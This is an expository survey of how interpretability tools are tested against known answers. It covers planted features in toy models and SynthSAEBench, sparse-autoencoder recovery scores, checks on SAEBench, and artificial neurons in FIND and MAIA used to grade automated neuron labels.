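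A random string of brackets is almost never balanced, so a network can reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "no". It could do this without learning the circuit's two steps, which check that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point in the string and that the two counts are equal at the end. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore included strings that fail only the first check and strings that fail only the second. Without such inputs, swapping one step's activations would rarely change the answer, and the losses could not make the network follow the circuit.

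Combining tasks caused another difficulty. A swap between two inputs can change the number that identifies the task, and the network must then check a string of letters for balanced brackets. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replace the invalid letters with randomly chosen brackets so that the program still has a defined answer for the network to match.

In such a network, one neuron might respond to an excess of closing brackets in one task and to a repeated letter in another. A correct label would have to mention both, and a labeller shown examples from only one task would miss the other response. The design makes such neurons possible, but no one has observed them in these networks. Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time before checking whether the neurons were polysemantic, and they published no results with sparse autoencoders.

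They also point out a problem for anyone who continues the work. If a sparse autoencoder trained on the shared MLP fails to find the expected features, either the autoencoder has failed or strict training has not produced the intended circuit. There is no source code to check, as there is for a debug symbol, so anyone who doubts the record has to analyse the network itself. The ablation results show that such doubts can be justified.

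Tests on ordinary language models are similarly ambiguous, because their correct answers are only hypotheses. In another part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues look for features that match the steps of a proposed algorithm, such as carrying a one into the tens column in two-digit addition. A method that was given the carry as its target seemed to find it in Llama-3.1, but failed on random pairs of sums. Its earlier success probably came from the tens digit of the answer, which had always changed along with the carry. The method may have failed because the model doesn't compute a separate carry at all. Across the tasks in this part of the benchmark, latents from sparse autoencoders matched the proposed steps no better than individual neurons did.

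Gupta and colleagues proposed assigning program steps to subspaces, meaning sets of directions within a component's activations, instead of to whole heads and MLPs. This would specify where in the activations `is_x` should appear, so a tester could compare that subspace directly with a latent. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such a benchmark. Tan and colleagues added eight models in 2026, but they still assigned steps to whole components, and each model performs one task.

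## Models with planted features but no names

The record for a strictly trained network covers only whole attention heads and MLPs, but a sparse autoencoder's latents are directions inside them. Researchers get a correct answer for every direction by planting the features themselves. They can build a toy model of superposition by planting features in the input data and training a small network on it. They can also build a synthetic activation model by planting directions in activations that no network computed.

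### Features in the input data

Elhage and colleagues turned to synthetic data because nobody had ground truth for the features of a trained network. Their input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A feature is usually 0 and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then rebuilds it:

h = Wx

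x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Training minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenter chooses for the feature:

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The experimenter knows which features exist before training, but has to check the lengths of the columns afterward to see which ones the network stored. A dropped feature has a column close to zero. Elhage and colleagues show this with five features and two dimensions. When all the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones in a dimension each and drops the rest. When each feature is 0 in 80% of inputs, the network stores four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

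Opposite directions work because of the ReLU. Suppose features A and B share one dimension, with A pointing up and B pointing down, and the bias is 0. If only A is active, with a value of 0.6, the readings are 0.6 for A and −0.6 for B. The ReLU turns the −0.6 into 0, so both outputs are correct. If B is also active, with a value of 0.5, the two nearly cancel, and the network returns 0.1 for A and 0 for B. This arrangement suits features that are rarely active together.

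*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features the same importance and classifies the outcomes by how many features the network represents. Up to *m* features can have perpendicular directions. Between *m* and *n*, some directions must overlap and some features are missing. At *n*, the network represents every feature.

The correspondence in a toy model is exact, because the experimenter reads it from the trained weights. The compiler's annotations for `sort_unique` became wrong when training changed how the compressed network stored a variable. *W* can't become outdated in this way, because training produces it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses this exact correspondence to test a method that splits a network's weights into simple parts. The correct answer is one matrix for each feature, containing that feature's column of *W* and zeros everywhere else.

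The third feature in such a model is only the third number in a list. Elhage and colleagues suggest it could stand for a floppy ear in an image model or a famous person in a language model, but the data contain no ears or people, so a labeller would have nothing to describe.

### Directions in the activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations directly, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each activation vector *a* is

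a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

Here dᵢ is a unit vector in the direction of feature *i*, cᵢ is the feature's strength, and *b* is a constant bias. The directions start out random, and a short optimisation then pushes them further apart. The generator produces each vector as follows.

1. It draws a normally distributed random number for every feature. The feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. The numbers are correlated across features, so some features tend to fire together.
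2. It gives each firing feature a strength, cᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ), where εᵢ is another random number. The averages μᵢ lie between 4 and 5.
3. It applies the hierarchy. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". If several children of one parent fire, the generator keeps one at random. It also makes the child stronger when the parent is stronger.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results.

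The hierarchy has 128 trees. Every parent has four children, and each tree has three levels below its root, so the trees contain 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features have no parents or children. The most common feature fires in 40% of vectors and the rarest in 0.05%. About 34 features are active at once.

The third step makes child features rarer, so the generator compensates. If a parent fires in 10% of vectors and its child should fire in 2%, the child needs a 20% chance of firing whenever the parent is active. The generator raises this chance slightly to make up for the times a child is switched off in favor of a sibling.

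To measure superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find each feature's closest neighbour and average the absolute cosine similarities. The result is about 0.15, which they estimate a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. A rough calculation gives an estimate of the interference this causes. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√768, or 0.036. If 34 features are active with a strength of about 4.5, their combined interference with a reading is typically about 0.036 × 4.5 × √34, or 0.9. An active feature adds about 4.5 to its own reading, so anyone who knew its direction could usually tell whether it was active, but an SAE has to find the direction first, and that is the hard part.

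The tester knows more with this design than with the toy model. They know every direction before SAE training begins, as well as which features are active in each vector and how strongly. But nothing uses these activations, so a feature has no effect that a label could describe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has or how correlated those features are, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to model.

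### Two scores for recovery

The first score, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the mean correlation coefficient, compares directions. An algorithm pairs the SAE's latents with planted features, using each at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If wⱼ is the direction of latent *j*, also with length 1, the score is

matched similarity = average of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over the pairs

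The second score measures how well each latent detects the planted feature with the closest direction. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that coincide with the feature's, and recall is the share of the feature's activations that the latent detects. The score is the average F1 over all latents.

Suppose there are three features with perpendicular directions and an SAE with three latents, A, B and C. The table gives the absolute cosine similarities.

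| Latent | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best pairing is A with 1, B with 2 and C with 3. The matched similarity is (1 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.87. B is closer to feature 1, but pairing them would leave A with feature 2 and reduce the total similarity from 2.6 to 1.8.

For the F1 score, suppose the test uses ten activation vectors. Feature 1 is active in vectors 1 to 4, feature 2 in vectors 4 to 6, and feature 3 in five of the ten.

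- A is active exactly when feature 1 is, so its F1 is 1.
- B is active whenever feature 1 or feature 2 is, which makes six vectors. As a detector for feature 1, it has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8.
- C is active in three of feature 3's five vectors and in no others. Its precision is 1 and its recall 0.6, so its F1 is 0.75.

The average is 0.85. Both scores are high, although no latent represents feature 2 properly. The F1 score excludes feature 2 because it isn't the closest feature to any latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also report the number of different features the latents track divided by the number of latents, which is two thirds here.

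Latent B also shows why a labelling test needs the planted features. If feature 1 were "dog" and feature 2 were "lead", the best label for B would be "dogs or leads", which is accurate for the latent but matches neither feature. The tester would know from the planted features that the SAE had merged the two. With a trained language model, the tester could not tell whether the SAE had merged two features, the model had a single feature for both, or the labeller had written a vague description.

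### Which SAEs find the planted features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million vectors each. The types differ mainly in how they restrict the number of active latents.

- A standard SAE penalises the sum of the activations.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in a batch of inputs.
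- Matryoshka does the same, but its first 128 latents must also reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first 512 and the first 2,048. This encourages the early latents to represent common, general features.
- Matching Pursuit picks one latent at a time. It finds the direction that best fits the vector, subtracts that part, and searches again in what remains.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. The ranking can change with the data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary much more, standard SAEs had the highest matched similarity.

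They tested Matching Pursuit with between 256 and 1,536 dimensions and a fixed number of features. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between directions. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average. With more overlap, explained variance fell for the other types but rose for Matching Pursuit, even as its recovery scores fell. Its step-by-step search apparently uses accidental overlaps that help it copy the vector but are unrelated to which features are active. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, a researcher would see only the better reconstruction.

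No SAE came close to perfect recovery, even though every feature is a direction, as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem is in the SAEs and their training, not in that assumption. As evidence, they trained linear classifiers using the correct answers and reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain the information needed to detect those features.

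However, their SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. They chose this size because researchers believe that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE this small could still get a perfect score by representing 4,096 features correctly and ignoring the other three quarters, since the matched similarity is an average over 4,096 pairs. But SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error, and a latent that mixes several features can reduce it more than one that represents a single feature. The low scores therefore reflect a conflict between the training goal and the test, as well as a failure to find directions.

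### Reconstruction without recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed this mismatch. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. The features are independent, with no hierarchy. They are equally common in one version, while in the other their frequencies range from about 1 in 16 vectors to 1 in 316,000, because features in language models also seem to vary widely in frequency.

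With equally common features, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none of the planted directions, even though their explained variances were 0.67 to 0.73, which many researchers would accept as reasonably good. Only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

The data may have had too many active features for the number of dimensions. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse data from few measurements, provides a way to check this. Recovering *k* active features out of *N* takes on the order of *k* ln(*N*/*k*) dimensions. The exact number depends on the method and the accuracy needed, so the following comparison is rough.

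| Data | Active features, k | All features, N | k ln(N/k) | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 20 | 3,200 | about 101 | 100 |
| SynthSAEBench | 34 | 16,384 | about 210 | 768 |

By this estimate, the data of Korznikov and colleagues are at the limit of what is possible, while SynthSAEBench is well within it. The directions are also closer together in the Korznikov data, where the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour should be roughly 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

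But a fourth type of SAE, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same data. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each vector, while BatchTopK keeps that number only on average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success shows that the task the other three types failed at was possible. This doesn't contradict the estimate, which concerns reading the active features from a single vector, whereas an SAE learns its directions from many vectors.

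When the features had unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other types recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK's result here doesn't show that the remaining directions could have been found, and the rarest features may have appeared too seldom to learn. All four types had an explained variance of about 0.71, so this measure didn't distinguish TopK from the others, even though TopK found about five times as many features.

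Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four types on SynthSAEBench's data. They then averaged each planted feature's similarity to its closest latent.

| SAE type | Similarity with 20 active latents | Similarity with 100 active latents | Explained variance with 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.891 |
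| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.840 |

Matryoshka comes last here, but it had the best recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, which did not include TopK. Testers can thus disagree about which SAE is best even when every correct answer is known. The two results are hard to compare because the training settings and measures differ. An average over planted features counts a feature without a latent as a failure, while an average over matched pairs leaves it out.

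### Checking the tests themselves

Planted features can also show whether other tests of SAEs work. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the tests in *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection that can score SAEs trained on language models only indirectly. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's data, recreated three of the tests with planted features, and checked whether the SAEs that recovered those features better also scored better on the tests. The comparison included a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true directions and strengths of 4,096 features.

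| Test | What a good SAE should allow | Rank correlation with matched similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Detecting a feature from only a few latents | 0.49 with 16 latents |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing one feature's latents without harming the detection of related features | −0.03 with 10 latents |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing an irrelevant feature that a classifier has come to rely on | 0.65 with 10 latents, −0.64 with 500 |

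Sparse probing was the most dependable of the three, and its correlation was higher for combinations of features. For single features, it could hardly distinguish between SAEs, because almost all of them were more than 99% accurate even though their matched similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and with 500 latents it tended to give better SAEs lower scores. Chanin recommends against using either this test or targeted probe perturbation.

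SAEBench also labels latents automatically and scores each label by how well it predicts which text excerpts activate the latent. Chanin could not check this test because it needs real text, which the planted features don't have. Five repetitions of the test on a real SAE for Gemma-2-2b gave an average score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so the score is repeatable, though it may still measure the wrong thing.

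Another of Chanin's experiments suggests that the labelling score doesn't test whether a label matches its latent's direction. Chanin shuffled the dictionary of an SAE for Gemma-2-2b, so that each latent was active on the same text as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The labelling score was 0.790 before and after. The labels still described the text correctly, but they no longer had anything to do with the directions. With planted features, the F1 score would reveal the mismatch, because each latent would be active for one feature and have the direction of another. The matched similarity would not, because the dictionary would still contain the same directions.

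An SAE with random weights scored 0.694 on the same test. *SAEBench* describes the test as using 14 excerpts for each latent, ten chosen at random and four from text that activates it. If none of the random excerpts activate the latent, a model that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time, which is slightly better than the random SAE's score.

### Attaching words to planted features

For a function in a stripped binary, the tester has an address and a name such as `bmp_create`. For feature 1,347 in SynthSAEBench, the tester has the exact direction and a list of every vector in which the feature is active, but no name beyond its number. Testers can therefore use models with planted features to check whether an SAE has found the correct features, but not whether a labeller has described them correctly, because there is no correct description to compare a label with.

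A tester could name the features afterwards, for example by calling one tree in the hierarchy "animal" and the features below it "dog" and "bird". But a labeller who saw only vectors could not guess these names, because naming the features would not change their activations. The tester would also have to produce matching text, perhaps by asking a language model to write a passage for each vector that mentions its active features. Each passage would need to mention about 34 features, and since the correlations are random, "dog" might regularly appear with "tax law". The answer key would be wrong wherever a passage accidentally omitted or added a feature.

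Starting with text is easier. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, built a toy model whose features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common words such as prepositions. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records, with a one or a zero, whether each word occurs in them. A network like the one Elhage and colleagues used then compresses these 10,000 values into, for example, 1,000 dimensions. Every planted feature has a word, a direction that the experimenter can read from the weights, and real text in which it occurs.

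Prieto and colleagues wanted to study how a network arranges correlated features rather than grade labels, but a labelling test would be simple to set up. A labeller would read the passages with the highest readings along one direction and propose a label. The correct label might be "contains the word December", and a script could check the proposed label's predictions against every passage.

Their results suggest the scoring would be less simple. In their model, interference is often useful. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so the network gives them overlapping directions, and the presence of one helps reconstruct the other. The twelve months form a circle, with words for seasons and holidays near the related months. When the network has only 200 dimensions, words cluster by topic or type, such as sports or verbs. SynthSAEBench has no such structure because it chooses its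 directions without regard to which features occur together.

A passage about Christmas would therefore raise the reading for "December" even if it never mentioned the month. A labeller might reasonably write "Christmas and the end of the year". That label is wrong if judged against the planted word, but it may describe the passages with high readings better than "December" does. An SAE trained on these activations might also produce one latent for winter, a sensible unit that matches no planted word. The tester would have to decide whether a label should name the planted feature or describe everything that raises the reading.

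Single words are also easy to label compared with many latents in language models, such as the one that Paulo and colleagues' method described as a return or reversal. A test with planted words would provide little evidence about labels for grammar, tone or abstract ideas. An experimenter can test those labels by writing the description first and then building a unit that follows it, which is how researchers make artificial neurons for testing labelling methods.

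## Artificial units built from a written description

When a tester builds a unit to match a written description, such as "related to road transport", that description is the unit's correct label.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpenAI's automatic neuron labels and a small set of "neuron puzzles". A researcher wrote each puzzle's activations by hand to fit a chosen role, so they don't come from a real neuron. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) used 19 of these puzzles to compare five ways of presenting activations to the labelling model. OpenAI's original prompt lists every token with its activation, while the simplest alternative shows the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens.

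Lee and colleagues graded each proposed label by comparing it with the correct one using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. The score was the cosine similarity between the two labels' vectors. Labels written by GPT-4 averaged 0.856 with the original prompt and 0.866 with the simplest alternative. Lee and colleagues consider such differences to be on the edge of statistical significance because there were so few puzzles.

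Scores on this scale are also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues used the same measure to compare GPT-3.5's and OpenAI's labels for randomly chosen GPT-2 neurons. The similarities were between 0.82 and 0.85, even though most of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 neurons were poor. A puzzle score of 0.86 is therefore only slightly higher than the similarity between two doubtful labels for the same neuron.

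### From a description to a unit

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides a much larger collection of 2,275 functions. A labelling method can run a function on any input, but receives only the output.

Of these functions, 1,000 take numbers and 1,000 take strings of letters, and nearly all are ordinary Python code. A numeric function might return the absolute value of its input. To make the task harder, Schwettmann and colleagues added random noise to some functions, replaced the correct values in others with random ones over part of the range, and trained small neural networks to imitate some of the formulas. Most of the string functions chain two operations. For example, one moves the last letter one place along the alphabet and then reverses the word, so "apple" becomes "flppa".

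The other 275 functions respond to the meaning of a word. Nobody can easily write "related to road transport" as a formula, so Schwettmann and colleagues had Vicuna-13B, an open language model from 2023, act out these units. A hidden prompt tells Vicuna to answer 1 if the input is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The unit's activation is

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. If Vicuna gives 0.72 to the answer 1 and 0.08 to the answer 0 for the word "lorry", the activation is 0.9.

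Of the artificial units, 140 respond to a single concept taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another 60 respond to either of two concepts, such as plants or winter sports, to imitate polysemantic neurons. The remaining 75 apply a factual relation, such as country to capital. Two thirds of these have an exception. For example, one returns "undefined" for every country in South America.

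The answer key is accurate only to the extent that Vicuna's outputs match the written descriptions, so Schwettmann and colleagues tested the match. For each single concept, they used ten related words chosen by people and ten distractors from the lists for other concepts. The average activation was 0.85 for related words and 0.08 for distractors. Vicuna's answers were also correct for 91.2% of the factual relations.

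Some units are weaker than these averages suggest. For "hiking", the related words averaged only 0.38. For "art", the related words averaged 0.99, but the distractors averaged 0.46. For one odd concept, "the relationship of an element to its class", the related words averaged 0.89 and the distractors 0.71. A labeller who correctly reported that this last unit is active for almost any word would be marked wrong under the answer key.

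### Grading by multiple choice

For the numeric and string functions, the labelling method also writes code, which the tester can run and compare with the original. To test a description in words, a grading model reads it with three examples, one from the function being described and two from other functions, and chooses the example that fits. If the concept is Greek mythology, the examples might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". Each function gets ten such questions, and random guessing would get a third of them right on average.

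Schwettmann and colleagues preferred this test to asking a model directly whether two descriptions agree. When asked directly, GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same concept. But the multiple-choice test will often miss that difference too, because it draws the wrong options at random from other functions. If the options are "lorry", "violin" and "enzyme", the label "transportation" is enough to pick out "lorry". The test would show that the label is too broad only if the wrong options included something like "ship".

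Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that vague descriptions can score well on the test. For the factual relations, the labelling models almost never found the exceptions, yet their descriptions scored slightly higher on functions with exceptions than on those without. Only two of the ten questions concern the exception, so a description that omits it can still do well on the other eight.

The score for numeric functions is similarly lenient. It is the average squared error divided by the average squared value of the function, for inputs from −128 to 128, and anything below 0.1 counts as a success. For example, if the function is |x| except that it returns about 64 for inputs between −10 and 10, an answer of |x| misses the exception completely but still counts as a success, with a score of about 0.05.

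The grading model is a version of Vicuna that Schwettmann and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. Before fine-tuning, Vicuna chose the right answer to only 39% of the questions about concepts, even when it had the correct description. Afterwards, it did so for 98%. However, the training questions used the correct descriptions of the same functions that the model would later grade. More reassuringly, human workers answered the same questions for 25 concept functions and 25 relation functions that GPT-4 had described, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.90 for concepts and 0.89 for relations.

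### What the models of 2023 could describe

Schwettmann and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 as agents that chose their own inputs, looked at the outputs and revised their guesses. For the units that Vicuna simulates, they also tried a fixed list of two related and eight unrelated words, with and without further experiments. The table gives GPT-4's success rates.

| Type of function and answer | Own inputs only | Fixed examples only | Fixed examples, then own inputs |
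|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, code | 0.33 | – | – |
| Strings, code | 0.23 | – | – |
| Strings, description | 0.82 | – | – |
| Concepts, description | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations, description | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, but that figure combines very different tasks. GPT-4 had a success rate of 82% when it described the string functions in words and 23% when it described the same functions in code. The code had to give exactly the right output on ten test inputs, so part of the gap probably comes from descriptions that sounded right but left out a detail.

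The results for concepts have a different explanation. The agents usually began with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", from which they could learn nothing about a unit for arachnids or for *The New York Times*. GPT-4's success rate rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when it was given two related words to start from. It had more trouble finding inputs that activate the unit than naming what those inputs had in common. The usual labelling procedure starts from excerpts that activate the latent, so 0.89 is the better guide to how well GPT-4 would have done with that procedure.

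The weaker models did much worse. When Llama 2 had to choose its own inputs, its success rate for concepts was 0.34, about the same as guessing, and it often made up a function's outputs without running it. These scores are out of date, since the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Running the test again would not fully show how much models have improved, because the functions and their correct descriptions have been public since 2023 and could be in a newer model's training data.

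### Artificial neurons for images

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to images with 85 artificial neurons. Each neuron responds to whatever a short text describes. The detector Grounded DINO draws boxes around the parts of an image that match the text, and another model, SAM, outlines the objects inside them. The neuron returns the outlined region and an activation, which is the detector's confidence that the concept is present.

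About half of the neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as stairs or fruit. A third group responds to one concept only if another is also present, such as a dog only if there is also a leash in the picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues took the concepts from a collection of 60,000 descriptions that people had written for neurons in real vision networks, and checked by hand that the detector could find each one.

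They used these neurons to test MAIA, an agent that runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that processes images. MAIA can look up the 15 pictures that activate a neuron most, generate new pictures and edit them. To examine the neuron for dogs with leashes, it could generate the same dog with and without a leash. The comparison system, MILAN, only describes a fixed set of pictures. Eight interpretability researchers also labelled a quarter of the neurons, using MAIA's tools.

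The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each comparison, they saw the correct label and two proposed descriptions, and chose the better match. Ten workers judged each comparison.

| Comparison | Share of choices in favour of the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA and MILAN | 0.73 |
| MAIA and human experts | 0.53 |
| Human experts and MILAN | 0.83 |

The result for MAIA and the human experts is best read as a tie. A quarter of the 85 neurons is about 21, and ten judgements for each make about 210 choices. With that many choices, two equally good labellers could easily score anywhere from 0.43 to 0.57. The paper gives a much smaller margin of error.

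A forced choice also shows only which description is better. In one example the correct label was "tail", and the two descriptions were "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly better, although the neuron's definition doesn't mention fluffiness. If both descriptions had been wrong, one would still have been chosen. The three figures therefore don't measure how many of MAIA's labels were correct.

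Rott Shaham and colleagues found a typical mistake. When a picture that MAIA had generated activated a neuron more strongly than any real picture, MAIA sometimes stopped experimenting and wrote a label that fitted only that picture. This happened with one underwater scene.

### Using known concepts to test the scores

Later work with known concepts has focused on the scores researchers use when there is no correct label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron for pets is active on the first three. The label "animal" has perfect recall, because it covers every picture that activates the neuron, and "dog" has perfect precision, because the neuron is active on every dog. The correct label, "pet", has both, so a tester who used only one of these measures could not tell it from one of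 the wrong labels. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

The paper turns this example into two checks. Both start with a correct label and a record of the inputs it applies to. The first check deletes about half of those inputs from the record at random, making the label too narrow. The second adds an equal number of random inputs, making it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both checks. Of 18 scores, only five passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all activation thresholds.

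Most of the other scores failed because they can't handle rare concepts. Suppose a latent is active in 100 of 10,000 excerpts, and a label covers those 100 plus 100 where the latent is inactive. The extra 100 lower accuracy only from 100% to 99%, but they lower F1 from 1 to 0.67. SAE latents are rarely active, so a score that barely drops for such a label is a poor choice for them.

The sample of inputs matters too. OpenAI calculated its simulation score from a mix of random excerpts and those with the strongest activations. In the study behind the two checks, when half of the sample came from the strongest inputs, the correlation fell noticeably for only 60% of the units with overly broad labels, but for more than 99% with an ordinary random sample. The researchers also tested how well each score separates correct labels from incorrect ones for neurons with known concepts. On a scale where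 1 is perfect and guessing gives almost 0, correlation scored 0.88 with an ordinary sample and 0.66 with the mixed one. A high simulation score from a mixed sample is therefore weak evidence that a label is narrow enough.

*LINE* (2026) describes a test called CoSy, which reverses the design of FIND and MAIA. CoSy starts with a real neuron and a proposed label, generates pictures from the label, and measures whether they activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do. It can test any neuron in a trained network because it doesn't need a known correct label. But the generated pictures only show things that fit the proposed label. If the neuron responds to all pets and the label is "dog", every generated dog activates the neuron and the label scores well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports that tests of this type favour labels that are too narrow.

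Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use artificial units with no written description. In each of 1,000 trials, they generate one unit and 1,000 candidate concepts, each a list with a 1 or a 0 for every input. The lists come from known probabilities, so the true similarity between the unit and each concept is known. The labelling method chooses the concept that looks most similar to the unit in a limited sample, and the error is the difference between that concept's true similarity and the highest true similarity among the candidates.

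The error falls with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many inputs roughly halve it. This helps researchers decide how much data a labelling method needs, especially for rare concepts. It doesn't test whether a method can put a concept into words, because the candidates have no verbal descriptions.

Yan and colleagues also show how to produce a short list of labels that probably includes the right one. They run the labelling method on many random resamples of the data and keep the most frequent labels. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and is clearly more similar to the neuron than any other. A tester can ensure this for an artificial unit but not for a neuron in a trained network.

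### When the builder and the labeller share an idea

A compiler needs no knowledge of bitmaps to attach the name `bmp_create` to the programmer's code. Vicuna, however, produces the unit's behaviour by interpreting the words "road transport", so any misinterpretation becomes part of that behaviour. For example, the unit's response to "bridge" or "bicycle" depends on whether Vicuna classifies the word as road transport. GPT-4 was trained on similar kinds of text and probably classifies such words in nearly the same way, which makes the unit easier for it to label.

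A feature in a trained network may respond to different inputs than its label suggests. The latent that Karne examined in Gemma-3-27B was labeled "Olympic athletes" but was inactive on a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic. A capable language model simulating a unit from the description "Olympic athletes" would probably respond to the sentence in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A collection of such artificial units would not include the kind of mismatch that made the real label wrong.

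Errors in the answer key can also go unnoticed when the detector and the labeling model make the same mistake. Suppose an artificial neuron for snakes also responds to ropes because the detector confuses the two. If GPT-4V also mistakes the ropes in the pictures for snakes, it will label the neuron "snakes". That label will match the key, even though an accurate label would also mention ropes.

Conversely, a labeller may notice something true that the answer key leaves out. Schwettmann and colleagues warn that Vicuna's learned biases might make a unit for mathematics respond more strongly to men than to women. An auditor would want to know about such a bias, but FIND's grading does not test for it, because the only irregularities in the answer key are those the researchers added on purpose.

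The words used to check Vicuna give some protection because people chose them, without relying on any model's idea of the concept. But most are clear examples, such as "humidity" for climate, so they barely test borderline cases. A tester could collect human judgements on borderline words and discard the units whose outputs don't match. FIND's numeric and string functions avoid the problem because their definitions are formulas or code, but they resemble the subjects of most feature labels less than FIND's other functions do.

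### Units without an inside

These artificial units have no weights to examine and no neighbouring neurons. The small trained networks among FIND's numeric functions are a partial exception, but the labelling method has access only to their outputs, and the known formula describes each network as a whole, not its individual neurons. A tester can't use artificial units to check whether an SAE has divided the activations sensibly, because the tester supplies the units already separated.

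*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* distinguishes two claims that a label can express. The first is that the neuron is active exactly when the input refers to a concept. The second is that the network uses the neuron to process that concept, which researchers test by changing the neuron's activation. Even GPT-4's most confident labels for GPT-2 neurons had high error rates on the first claim and little or no support for the second. Artificial units can provide ground truth only for the first claim, because nothing depends on their activation.

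Schwettmann and colleagues reply that almost every automatic method includes a step that describes a unit from its inputs and outputs alone. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still calls OpenAI's 2023 approach the dominant one. In that approach, the labelling model receives only excerpts and activations, so its task is the same whether the activations came from GPT-2 or from Vicuna following a prompt. The missing weights are not a serious objection for methods like this, but they are for methods that also use a unit's effect on the output. Information about that effect would be needed to label the latent that Paulo and colleagues found to produce words about reputation.

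The reply doesn't address another weakness. Every unit has a short description by design, so the method is least able to build the units that are hardest to put into words. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that their detector can't imitate neurons that respond to edges, or to the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle tyres. In the study by Kim and colleagues, only about half of an SAE's latents had a good explanation.

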